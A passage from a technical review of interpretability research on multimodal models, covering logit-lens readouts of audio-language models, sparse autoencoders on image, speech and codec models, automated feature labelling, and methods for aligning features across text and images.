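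The words often build up in pieces. Sternberg and colleagues saw "king" before "kingdom" and "pack" before "Pakistan", and sometimes a mishearing, such as "line" for "lime". They also found words that nobody had said. After the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", "London" became readable, and across their factual prompts the correct answer reached the top ten in 42% of cases. Some of these words are predictions of what comes next. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) shows that when a dialogue model is listening to a user say "pros and cons", the logit lens already returns "cons" during the word "and".

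It is less clear whether models rely on this internal text. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, removed the directions that predict text from two audio-language models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, and accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.3% on every task. Removing the same number of random directions from Ultravox lowered its accuracy on classifying news topics only from 82.9% to 78.9%. Billa concludes that the models need the text representations. But guessing among the four news topics would give 25% accuracy, so accuracy near zero suggests that the models had stopped producing usable answers. Billa kept the erasure active while the models wrote their answers, which may have damaged their ability to write anything.

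In a more informative test, Billa took the words that the logit lens found in Ultravox's last layer and gave them to a separate copy of the language model Ultravox is built on. Only about a third of these words were in the true transcript. The copy's answers still agreed with Ultravox's on news topics, at 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, but agreement was only 0.14 on sentiment and 0.25 on common-sense questions. A few readable keywords are enough to identify a topic, but they miss information that Ultravox uses when the exact wording matters.

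Models may also process spoken words differently from written ones. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, used activation patching on SpiritLM, another model trained on mixed speech and text. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt and restored activations one at a time. Restoring activations at the subject strongly affected the answer for written prompts, but the effect was much weaker and more spread out for spoken ones. This may be partly because a spoken name covers many more tokens, so each restored activation carries less of the name.

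### Swapping the sound under the same question

In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026, not the Fan team that studied visual tokens) make the most ambitious claim about sound. They argue that the answer to a question about a recording becomes readable in the middle layers of Qwen3-Omni before the model writes anything, and that the readable words include inferences as well as transcription. If so, an observer could follow a model's reasoning even when it answers directly, without writing any reasoning out.

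Their main test used 140 clips from MMAU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about audio. For each of the four options, they looked up the rank of its first token at every audio position in layers 17 to 38 of the model's 48, and kept the best rank. They took the option with the best rank as the readout's answer, so "lion" at rank 3 would beat "wolf" at rank 200. They used the layer range from earlier work on text models by Gurnee and colleagues rather than tuning it on their own clips.

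Such a readout can be correct without reflecting the sound, because some words rank higher than others whatever the recording contains. Fan and colleagues therefore use a waveform-swap control, in which they keep the question and options identical and run the model with the real clip, a mismatched clip from the same category, or silence. In Qwen3-Omni, the audio comes before the question, so the options can't influence the activations at the audio positions. Any success with silence or the wrong clip must come from a general preference for certain words, and the researchers subtract it.

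The reported scores are balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to each position the correct option can take. Always choosing the most common position would score about 46% on ordinary accuracy but 25% on balanced accuracy, the same as guessing.

| Layers | Real clip | Mismatched clip | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.0% | 31.8% | 38.0% |
| Middle (17–38) | 40.0% | 32.2% | 21.8% |
| Late | 48.9% | 26.3% | 34.7% |

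In the middle layers, words ranked better with the real clip than with silence (p = 0.00005) or the mismatched clip (p = 0.015), so the sound affects which words are readable there. The mismatched clip is the fairer comparison because it had nearly as many audio positions as the real clip (an average of 44, compared with 48). Silence has fewer positions, which gives each word fewer chances to reach a good rank.

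The evidence that the middle layers are special is weaker. It depends on the silent condition, which scores 38.0% in the early layers, far above guessing, although silence contains nothing to read. The real clip scores 7.8 points higher than the mismatched clip in the middle layers, compared with 9.2 points higher in the early layers and 22.6 in the late ones. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the signal keeps growing towards the output. They argue only that the signal separates most cleanly from the preference for certain words in the middle layers.

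The test was repeated on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an older model with 28 layers and a different internal design. The gap between the real clip and silence was again small in the early layers and large in the middle ones (p < 0.001). Both models belong to the same family, so the result may not hold for other developers' models.

To test whether the model uses the information, the researchers chose ten clips for which it answered correctly with the sound and incorrectly without it. They copied activations at the audio positions from the run with sound into the run without it, one range of layers at a time. Copying the early layers restored all ten correct answers, the middle layers nine, and the late layers none. The answer therefore depends on activations at the audio positions until some point before the last fifth of the network. After that point, other positions already hold the necessary information.

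The patching experiment shows only roughly where the model uses the sound. A patch in the early layers changes everything that the later layers compute from it. A middle-layer patch at the text positions also restored nine of the ten answers, so the text positions hold the information at that depth too. More importantly, each patch copied whole activations, including everything that the logit lens can't read. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses the activations in which the words appear, but not whether it uses the words themselves. To test that, the researchers would have to remove only the direction for a word such as "lion" and see whether the answer changed.

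### The Nixon and Kennedy clips

The researchers' best example pairs a recording with a multiple-choice question about which president was forced to resign, with the correct answer, Nixon, among the options. Qwen3-Omni produced a garbled fragment when asked to transcribe the clip, and its description mentioned a president, a politician and a senator but not Nixon or Watergate. Yet the logit lens ranked "water" and "gate" first at neighbouring audio positions. "Scandal" ranked first from the earliest layers, and "president" and "Nixon" reached the top around the start of the middle layers. The model can't have copied "Nixon" from the options, because the question comes after the audio.

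Fan and colleagues interpret this as a chain of inference from the event to the person. But the speaker may have said some of these words, and the model may have registered them internally without transcribing them. This would fit the fact that "Watergate" appears in pieces, as spoken words did in the experiments by Sternberg and colleagues. It would also fit the fact that "scandal" is at the top from the earliest layers, since a word inferred from "Watergate" should appear later. The researchers think it unlikely that the words were spoken, because both of the model's attempts to transcribe the clip missed them, but they concede that the omissions don't prove this. An accurate human transcript would be better evidence.

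They are more cautious about a clip on the Kennedy assassination, which is paired with the question of which US city it happened in. "Assassination" ranks first throughout the middle layers, but the model's transcript includes "the assassination of President John F.", so the word is at least partly transcription. "Kennedy" is not in the transcript and appears only in the last layers. Next-word predictions are strongest in those layers, and "Kennedy" is the obvious word after "John F.", so it need not reflect any reasoning about the event. The answer, "Dallas", becomes readable from the printed option and ranks first only in the late layers at the position where the model writes.

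Recordings without speech are better evidence that the readout can go beyond transcription. When the model was given a roar, "lion" appeared across the middle layers and the model answered correctly. When the researchers replaced the sound with the model's own written description of it, "lion" was almost absent outside the printed options and the model answered "wolf". Words also appeared in languages not spoken in the recording. The Chinese word for music ranked first somewhere in 30% of music clips and in 6% of other clips, so it tracked the content of the recording. These cases show that the lens can read out words for a sound and its category, but they involve much less inference than the proposed chain from Watergate to Nixon.

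### How much of a "thought" is readable?

The researchers picked the example clips to illustrate the effect, and these clips are not typical. Across the 140 clips, the median best rank of the correct answer in the middle layers was 2,297, out of a vocabulary of 152,064. That is much better than the median of 26,241 with silence, but someone who read the top few words at each position would usually not have found the answer.

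Taking the best rank also makes the readout look clearer than it is. With 48 audio positions and 22 layers, each word has more than 1,000 chances to rank highly. The waveform swap corrects for this when real and mismatched clips are compared over the whole set, but it can't show whether a striking word in one clip is meaningful. For ten clips, the researchers also checked unrelated words such as "banana" and "guitar". These were readable in 0.12% of the combinations of position and layer, compared with 1–34% for words related to the answer, so the words in these examples are unlikely to be noise.

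Even in the clips Fan and colleagues examined, the relevant word was readable at only 4–30% of the audio positions, including 5 of 34 in the Kennedy clip. They say that a randomly chosen position often looks like noise. Researchers running a multiple-choice test know which four words to look for, but someone monitoring a model would have to pick out the few meaningful words among hundreds of others without knowing the answer. The logit lens may also miss some content that a better readout would find, as LatentLens did for images. Sparse autoencoders, which a later section covers, don't need a matching word.

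The experiments also use only ordinary questions, such as which animal is roaring. The researchers propose the readout as a possible monitor for speech agents, which can act on what they hear without writing down any reasoning. They have not yet tested whether it can reveal an upcoming refusal, a made-up answer or a decision to use a tool.

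## Do sparse autoencoders find meaningful features in images and sound?

Unlike the readouts in the previous two sections, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can pick out properties that have no short name. They can find features that nobody thought to look for, but people or other models then have to name them, which is hard, especially for sound.

### How an SAE takes an activation apart

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, use a common version called the TopK SAE. For an activation x, it computes

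z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · (x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc gives every feature a score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature. The second line multiplies these directions by the remaining scores and adds them up, which gives the reconstruction x̂. The vector b is a learned offset. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the reconstruction error, usually

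loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Suppose the activation over the red bus has only three numbers, x = (3, 2, 0.5), and b is zero. The SAE has four features: "red" along (1, 0, 0), "vehicle" along (0, 1, 0), "wet road" along (0, 0, 1) and "blue" along (−1, 0, 0). If the encoder uses the same directions, the scores are 3, 2, 0.5 and −3. ReLU changes the −3 to 0. With k = 2, TopK keeps the 3 and the 2, so z = (3, 2, 0, 0). The decoder adds three times "red" and twice "vehicle", which gives x̂ = (3, 2, 0). The loss is 0.5² = 0.25, because TopK dropped "wet road". Real SAEs are much larger. The one Lanza and colleagues use on LLaVA-NeXT-8B has 131,072 features and keeps 256 for each token.

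The loss has no term for concepts. In the example, an SAE that replaced "red" and "vehicle" with a single "red bus" feature and kept "wet road" would still reconstruct the activation perfectly. If red buses are common in the training data, training may produce this merged feature, although most people would see two concepts.

Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as happens in real models, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. But the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the true directions, and the other three each recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. One of those three was BatchTopK,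 which keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of activations rather than for each activation separately. Several of the audio studies below use it.

### Choosing training data with image features

An SAE trained on text may fail on a model that also takes images. In *SAE-V*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained some SAEs on text alone and others, which they call SAE-V, on web pages that mix text and images. Their SAEs limit the number of active features with a penalty on the scores instead of a TopK step. In Chameleon, a model that turns images into tokens from a fixed list, the text-trained SAE had nearly 25,000 features active on average, compared with 50 for SAE-V. Replacing the model's activations with the text-trained SAE's reconstructions harmed the model more than setting the activations to zero. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the text-trained SAE remained sparse but was still less accurate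 than SAE-V at reconstructing activations.

Lou and colleagues then used the features to choose training data, a test that doesn't require anyone to name them. For each feature, they found the K text tokens and the K visual tokens on which it was most active, and gave the feature a cross-modal weight:

ω = (1/K) Σ (t_i · v_i) / (‖t_i‖ ‖v_i‖)

Here t_i and v_i are the model's activations at the i-th text token and the i-th visual token on these lists. A feature that is most active on the word "dog" and on patches of dogs gets a high weight if the model represents the two similarly. A training example's score is the sum of the weights of its active features, and the filter keeps the highest-scoring examples.

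They tried this on 40,000 examples of preference data, in which each question about an image comes with a better and a worse answer. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended questions about images, LLaVA-NeXT-7B trained on the top 20% of the data achieved 108% of the score it got when trained on all of it. A simpler filter, which counts the features active on both text and image tokens, reached 115% with half of the data. The two percentages imply slightly different scores for the full dataset, about 96 and 94, so the exact gains are uncertain. The cross-modal filter beat random selection at every proportion they tried. On Chameleon with another dataset, it reached 125% with a tenth of the data.

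The features carry information about which examples are useful, but the cross-modal weights may not explain the gains. The score is a sum, so it also rises with the number of active features, and a filter that only counts active features generally beat random selection too. IFD, an existing method that trains an additional model to rate the examples, did about as well and had a slightly higher peak. The gains also don't show that each feature represents a single concept, since a feature that merges "red" and "bus" could be just as useful for choosing data.

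### Features for both pictures and words

Labelling requires more care when a feature is active on both images and text. Lanza and colleagues give the example of a "breakfast food" feature in LLaVA-NeXT, which is active on pictures of breakfasts and on words such as "eggs" and "bacon". A method that tested the feature on only images or only text would classify it as visual or textual, respectively.

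They therefore collect two sets of examples for each feature: the five with the highest average activation over the image patches, and the five with the highest average over the words. A larger VLM, LLaVA-72B, generates a label for each set. For the image label, they give it only the patches where the feature is active, with the rest blacked out, plus the question and answer that came with each picture. For the text label, they give it the active words in brackets and the pictures. They count the feature as multimodal if the two labels have a cosine similarity above 0.8 according to two separate text encoders. Otherwise, they assign it to the modality whose label fits its examples better.

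This method classified 2,291 of the first 5,000 features as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal, and left about 2,100 unclassified. An earlier image-only method had assigned visual labels to 1,391 of the same features. The number of multimodal features depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 249 features with both kinds of label, 223 pass at a threshold of 0.7 but only 23 at 0.9. The threshold applies to the similarity between two phrases, so a multimodal feature can be missed when the phrases describe the same concept in different words.

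The new visual labels seem to be better. On average, a feature's label ranked among the best matches for its own images 66–67% of the time, compared with 22–25% for the earlier method. But the comparison uses the same images that produced the labels, and the new method has fewer visual labels to rank, which probably makes the test easier. The two methods scored almost the same on a test that compared the images with broad categories such as "object" or "colour".

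### How cleanly do concepts separate in sound?

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the encoder layers of Whisper and of HuBERT, a speech model that learns by filling in masked parts of recordings. Each SAE has 6,144 features and learned from about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds.

The researchers trained an SAE again from a different random seed and counted how many features recurred. They matched two features if the frames in which both are active make up more than half of the frames in which either is active. If each feature is active in 100 frames, they must share at least 67. On recordings of read speech, 7% of HuBERT's features recurred at layer 1, 48% at layer 7, 70% at layer 10 and 51% at layer 12. The researchers' claim that more than half of the features recur is therefore true only of the late layers, and on environmental sounds the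 share at layer 12 was 30%. They published counts from different seeds only for HuBERT.

A feature that recurs across SAEs trained on the same layer is less likely to be an accident of training. One that doesn't recur may still reflect something in the model, because a limited dictionary can divide up the same activations in several ways, so a "laughter" feature found in one SAE may be missing from another. Even fewer features are shared between models. In the layers compared, at most 3% of HuBERT's features had a match in Whisper.

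The researchers also tested how many features they had to remove to erase a concept. Using recordings of five people pronouncing letters, they removed features one at a time, starting with those that best distinguished the letter "A". After each removal, they trained a new classifier to recognise the letter from the remaining features. They had to remove 1,152 features, or 19%, before "A" almost disappeared. Recognition of the other vowels stayed good until they had removed more than 27%, which is why they report a range of 19–27%. The vowels are therefore partly separated, but each is spread over a large share of the SAE's features. The researchers note that erasing a concept such as gender from a text SAE can require removing only tens of features.

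The number of features that must be removed to erase a concept also depends on the classifier. With standard regularisation, which discourages large weights, removing 160–400 features (3–6%) was enough. This may be an underestimate, because a restricted classifier can miss information that remains. But the unrestricted classifier had more features than training examples and was numerically unstable. Either way, a concept that is easy to detect can be hard to remove, since one or two features were enough to recognise a vowel but hundreds of others also carried information about it.

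The researchers used SAE features to steer Whisper away from detecting speech where there is none. They counted a detection as false if Whisper gave "no speech" a probability below 0.5 for a clip without speech. They trained a classifier to predict these errors from the SAE features, then shifted the 100 features with the largest weights, each in the direction that should reduce the errors. False detections fell from 37% of clips to 11%, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. A shift three times as large almost eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

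About a quarter of the improvement came from replacing Whisper's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, before any steering. This alone reduced the average rate to about 30%, mostly because of one dataset, and the researchers don't know why. The rest of the improvement is good evidence that the selected features influence Whisper's decision. Steering with these features also had a larger effect than steering with a single direction computed without an SAE, which reduced the rate to about 22%. But shifting only the most predictive feature changed little, so no single feature seems to control false detections.

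A follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), reduced the "hallucination rate" from 72.6% to 14.1% in a small version of Whisper and from 86.9% to 27.3% in a large one. The rates start higher than in the earlier study because the broader definition includes any clip for which Whisper is confident in its transcript. Both studies rely on Whisper's own probabilities, so neither measure directly counts invented sentences.

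Separation is also incomplete in speech codecs, which compress recordings into codes that many speech models use as audio tokens. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (March 2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues trained SAEs on four codecs and tested how well a classifier could recognise accents from the features. In a September 2026 paper with the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues changed features associated with gender, age or accent in five codecs and measured the resulting speech. The speaker's apparent gender usually changed as intended, but age and accent changed less predictably. Changing the features also generally made the words harder to recognise and lowered the estimated sound quality, so the features encoded more than the trait.

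### Putting names to sounds

A researcher studying a text feature can read the words on which it is most active. A speech feature may be active for only a few hundredths of a second, and the researcher has to work out which property of the sound activates it.

*AudioSAE* describes an automatic method for labelling features. It joins the moments when a feature is active into two-second clips, a captioning model describes the clips, and a language model summarises the descriptions. Some of the resulting labels were specific, such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping". But a feature that was clearly active on the syllable "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking", which is too general, because the captioning model was trained mostly on music and sound effects and missed the phonetic detail.

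Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, developed a more elaborate method for the language model inside Qwen2-Audio. They select the clips that best represent a feature using

r = mean activation × coverage

where coverage is the share of the clip's tokens on which the feature is active. A clip with a mean activation of 0.5 and a coverage of 0.8 scores 0.4. A clip with one loud click might have a mean of 0.6 but a coverage of 0.1, and it would score only 0.06. The researchers then keep the 5,000 features whose top clips are most alike, according to CLAP. An audio-language model captions the top four clips for each feature, and a text model names what the captions have in common.

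Experts listened to the clips for 50 of the resulting concepts and rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names based on the model's raw activations. Steering with SAE features changed 75% of answers from "neutral" to "happy", compared with 13% for raw activations, but only 47% from "happy" to "angry". These results describe only the most coherent features, because the researchers had filtered out the others. The coverage term also favours sounds that last for most of a clip, so the method is probably less suited to features for a single consonant.

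Most labels describe when a feature is active, but some information may lie in how strongly it is active. In their March study, Wang and colleagues tested these separately by giving the accent classifier either a list of the active features or only the activation strengths. The list was more useful for Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, two codecs trained to capture phonetic content, while the strengths were more useful for DAC, which represents mainly acoustic properties. A label such as "active on vowels" could therefore be correct but leave out the information about accent.

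### Does a low score fault the feature or the label?

Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, labelled text and sound features in the same model. The model, CosyVoice3, reads a text prompt and then generates speech tokens of 40 milliseconds each. The researchers took the 20 positions where each feature had its highest activation and labelled the feature audio if at least 80% of these were speech tokens, text if at most 20% were, and mixed otherwise.

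Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a one-sentence label for each feature based on its five strongest image or audio examples. Gemini then rated from 0 to 10 how well each item in a new, shuffled set matched the label. Some items were weaker examples of the same feature, and the others came from different features. The researchers summarise the ratings as an AUROC. If two examples of the feature get 8 and 4 and two items from other features get 5 and 1, the example of the feature has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

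At layer 20, with 668 features in each group, the scores were:

| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.921 |
| Audio | 0.653 |
| Mixed | 0.558 |

Guessing would give 0.5. The order was the same in the other layers the researchers tested, although mixed features reached 0.69 in one of them.

A low score can have several causes. The feature may respond to unrelated things, so no short label fits. The label may be wrong, or it may be right but describe something that Gemini can't detect. Items from other features may also match the label by chance, for example if the label is "a male voice" and many of the clips have male speakers.

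The test is harder for audio than for text, even if the features are equally clear. A text item marks the exact word on which the feature is active. An audio item is a one-second clip, equivalent to 25 speech tokens, and Gemini is told only that the relevant moment is near the middle. The higher score for text (0.921, compared with 0.653 for audio) is therefore poor evidence that text features are clearer. Some audio features got perfect scores, including one for the sound "k", so at least some are clear enough for Gemini to identify from the clips.

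Some of the features themselves also seem to be flawed. Koriagin and colleagues inspected mixed features and found that they often seemed to combine several unrelated patterns. The SAE also reconstructed speech tokens less accurately than text tokens at layer 20. A feature labelled "the sound of human laughter" scored only 0.75. In a separate test at the same layer, probes using all the features distinguished laughter from neutral speech perfectly, but a probe using the single best feature reached an AUROC of only 0.695. Laughter is apparently spread over many features at that layer, so even a perfect labeller might not find one that matches it closely.

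Spread-out features can still have specific effects. Increasing the activation of another feature, labelled as laughter-like sounds, raised the probability of laughter in the generated speech from 0.015 to 0.791, according to a separate classifier. Changing a feature for speaking rate in one direction lengthened the speech from about 4 seconds to 10.6 seconds, and changing it in the other shortened the speech to 2.8 seconds. These experiments test a label without relying on Gemini to interpret the audio, but they cover only three features, which the researchers chose because they seemed promising.

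High scores are also hard to interpret. Gemini both wrote and scored the labels, so a label could score well because Gemini made the same mistake twice. A good score also shows only that a description predicts where a feature is active, not that the feature reflects anything the model learned. In text models, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with some parts held at or near random values had label scores of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and in many settings the label scores were similar to those for trained models.

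To separate the two kinds of error, researchers could have people label and score the same clips, or use a different model as the scorer. Koriagin and colleagues say both checks are still needed. If people agreed on a label that Gemini missed, the error would be in Gemini's labelling. If they found no common property either, the problem would more likely be the feature itself.

Another option is to replace labels with measurements. Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the compressed representations that music generators use, then trained linear probes to predict measured properties from the features. The probes chose the correct pitch out of 66 options 75–87% of the time. Accuracy was 17–63% for loudness, with 20 options, and 17–46% for timbre. The probe's weights show which features predict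 a given pitch, so nobody has to describe a clip in words. But this works only for measurable properties chosen in advance, so it gives up the main advantage of an SAE, finding features that nobody had thought to look for.

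## Does one internal feature stand for the same concept in text, images and sound?

Suppose a feature in a language model is active whenever a text describes a weapon. If it is also active on a photograph of a gun and on the sound of a shot, researchers can build a weapon detector from text, which is plentiful and easy to label, and use it on images and audio too. If the model uses a different feature for weapons in pictures, the text detector will miss them, and researchers will need new labelled data for each modality.

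A feature that is active on both words and pictures doesn't necessarily stand for one concept. It may respond to unrelated things, as many of the mixed features in the speech model CosyVoice3 seemed to. Two features can also have the same label but differ in direction or causal role, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out. A feature can serve as a detector if its activity tracks the concept in both modalities, but using it to steer the model also requires the model to use the same direction for both.

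### The Golden Gate Bridge, and faces made of text

The best-known evidence for shared features comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024). They trained SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which takes text and images. The training data were all text, but some features were also active on images. One such feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in images and in text. On the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge, it had the highest average activation of any feature in every language shown, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. When they fixed the feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

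The evidence about images consists of examples for features the researchers selected. They measured how specific these features are on about 1,000 activations each, all from text. They also had difficulty measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present. A detector needs sensitivity, because a feature that is active on some pictures of the bridge may miss others.

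*Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, October 2025) reports a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to eyes. It is active on prose about eyes in several languages, on the "@" signs used as eyes in a face made of keyboard characters (ASCII art), and on the circles used as eyes in SVG, a code for drawing shapes. The researchers had removed all comments that might identify the drawing. An "@" alone did not activate the feature, and an SVG circle did so only after an earlier line had drawn the outline of a face. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, reducing a "say smile" feature made the model draw a frown, and a smaller reduction produced a straight mouth.

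All three forms, including the ASCII art and SVG code, reach the model as ordinary text tokens, without an image encoder or a projector. The experiment shows that a feature can respond to the same concept across different ways of depicting it in text, but it doesn't test whether the feature also responds to a photograph of an eye. The researchers present the results as preliminary.

### Why features for pictures and captions split

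CLIP and similar models seem a likely place to find shared features, because their training aligns pictures with captions. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, tested this at Harvard's Kempner Institute. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features on the outputs of four such models, CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, and gave each feature a modality score:

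modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

A feature that averages 0.9 on images and 0.1 on text scores 0.9, and a score of 0.5 means equal use on both. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1, and almost all heavily used features were active mainly on one modality. The Modality Dominance Score is a similar measure that sorts features into vision-dominant, language-dominant and cross-modal ones.

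The heavily used features are unlikely to be accidents of training. Just 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for 99% of the total activation. When the researchers retrained an SAE from different random seeds, these 512 features had a stability of 0.92, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.16 for all 4,096.

Features for different modalities can still be related. For an image feature i and a text feature j, the researchers compute a bridge score:

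B(i, j) = average over pairs of (activation of i on the picture × activation of j on its caption) × (d_i · d_j)

where d_i and d_j are the directions of the two features. The score is high only if the features are active on matching pictures and captions and also point in similar directions. If an image feature for red buses and a text feature for red buses are often active together but point at right angles, their score is zero. The researchers found many high-scoring links, often between clusters of related features.

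They also found that many directions barely distinguish images from text, even though the corresponding features are active on only one of them. They attribute this to the SAE keeping only its highest scores, which would exaggerate the difference between images and text. Suppose a "bus" feature scores 1.1 on captions about buses and 0.9 on photographs of buses, and a feature needs about 1.0 to be kept. The feature will then be active on the captions and inactive on the photographs, although the scores are close.

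Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that part of the split is in the embeddings themselves. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. For each of 65 kinds of object, such as those human annotators had marked in photographs, they picked the feature in each SAE that best indicated the object. The cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the two features' directions averaged 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees.

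Two SAEs trained separately would differ somewhat even on the same data, so the researchers also compared features from separately trained SAEs within one modality. These features were closer together than image-text pairs. Some of the remaining distance may come from imperfect matches, for example if the best image feature for "dog" responds mainly to one type of dog. But the result helps explain why an SAE would use two features for one concept, because if the directions differ, two features reconstruct the embeddings more accurately than one.

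### Training features to align

Several teams have changed the training of SAEs so that pictures and captions activate the same features. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, train on pairs and add a penalty to the usual reconstruction errors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ √(z_i² + w_i²)

Here x and y are the embeddings of a picture and its caption, z_i and w_i are the activations of feature i on each, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the picture activates feature 1 with strength 1 and the caption activates feature 2 with strength 1. The sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If both activate feature 1 instead, the sum is √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is smaller when they share a feature. The method also uses cross-modal masking, which switches off the same random set of features for the picture and the caption,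 so both have to use the remaining features.

To test the alignment, the researchers classified pictures by comparing each picture's SAE activations with those for the name of each class. This works only if pictures and words share some features. They did the same for music with CLAP.

| Test | Standard SAE | Group-sparse SAE with masking | Original embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 65.7% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
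| Pictures, ImageNet classes | 30.3% | 37.3% | 68.6% |
| Music genres | 37.6% | 67.2% | 71.0% |
| Musical instruments | 26.5% | 35.4% | 33.9% |

The method clearly improves alignment for sound as well as images, although on ImageNet it recovers only a small part of what the standard SAE loses. Kaushik and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, any dictionary split by modality can be replaced by one in which every matching pair shares a feature. However, the new dictionary has one extra feature for every pair in the data, so it could give each pair its own feature. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the shared features are general concepts.

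Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from an assumption about shared concepts, which they call Iso-Energy. If a feature stands for a concept that appears in both modalities, its average squared activation should be the same on images and text:

average of z_k² over images = average of z_k² over text

One training method adds a small reward when a picture and its caption activate the same features. On six models of the CLIP and SigLIP families, this barely affected reconstruction, but features active on both pictures and captions accounted for more of the match between them. The ratio of these features' contribution to that of features active on only one of the two rose about 13-fold in one CLIP model and 1.6- to 3.9-fold in the others.

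When the researchers then removed the single-modality features, accuracy at matching pictures with captions fell by at most 0.021 in five of the models and by 0.125 in the smaller CLIP model. They conclude that the alignment between pictures and captions comes from shared features, whereas Papadimitriou and colleagues had attributed it to links between separate features. In the smaller CLIP model, however, some of the features that looked specific to one modality still helped with the matching.

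*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2026) imposes alignment more directly and also works across different models. Its "Global TopK" step selects the same features for every version of an input, such as a photograph processed by two image models and the photograph's caption. A second loss requires the activations from one model to reconstruct the embeddings of another. On the Open Images dataset, alignment reached a Jaccard similarity of 0.80, more than three times that of earlier methods. Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both, so two sets of nine features with eight in common would score 0.80. The method forces the inputs to use the same features, so a high overlap is partly built in.

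### Does alignment discover a shared concept or create one?

If a model uses one direction for "bus" in both modalities but a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits it into two features, training the SAE to align features across modalities can recover the shared concept. But if the model uses two directions, this training may merge them into a feature that the model doesn't have.

Lee and colleagues analysed the second case mathematically for a single concept whose image and text directions have cosine similarity ρ. With a weak alignment term, the best SAE keeps both directions. Once the term is strong enough, the best SAE replaces them with one direction halfway between the two, and the reconstruction error for each modality rises from zero to

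(1 − ρ)/2 × average of z²

where z is the strength of the concept. At the average distance they measured, ρ is about 0.49, so the merged feature would leave about a quarter of the concept's squared strength unexplained. This holds for both the group-sparse and the equal-energy loss. An even stronger group-sparse penalty switches the feature off completely.

Dhimoïla and colleagues tested for this problem on artificial data in which they knew the true features. When the shared concepts had different directions in the two modalities, the aligned SAE and the standard one both recovered the true pattern of activations with an accuracy of about 0.82, so alignment didn't seem to invent shared features. When the directions were identical, alignment raised accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52. These results are compatible with the mathematics because the researchers gave the alignment term a very small weight,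 which they chose by increasing it until the explained variance fell by almost 0.05. This limits merging but doesn't rule it out.

Lee and colleagues propose avoiding the choice by training separate SAEs and matching their features afterwards. They calculate how strongly each image feature's activity correlates with each text feature's activity on matching pairs, then find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. They compared the methods on CLIP embeddings:

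| Method | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first | Correct picture ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| One SAE, equal-energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| One SAE, group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

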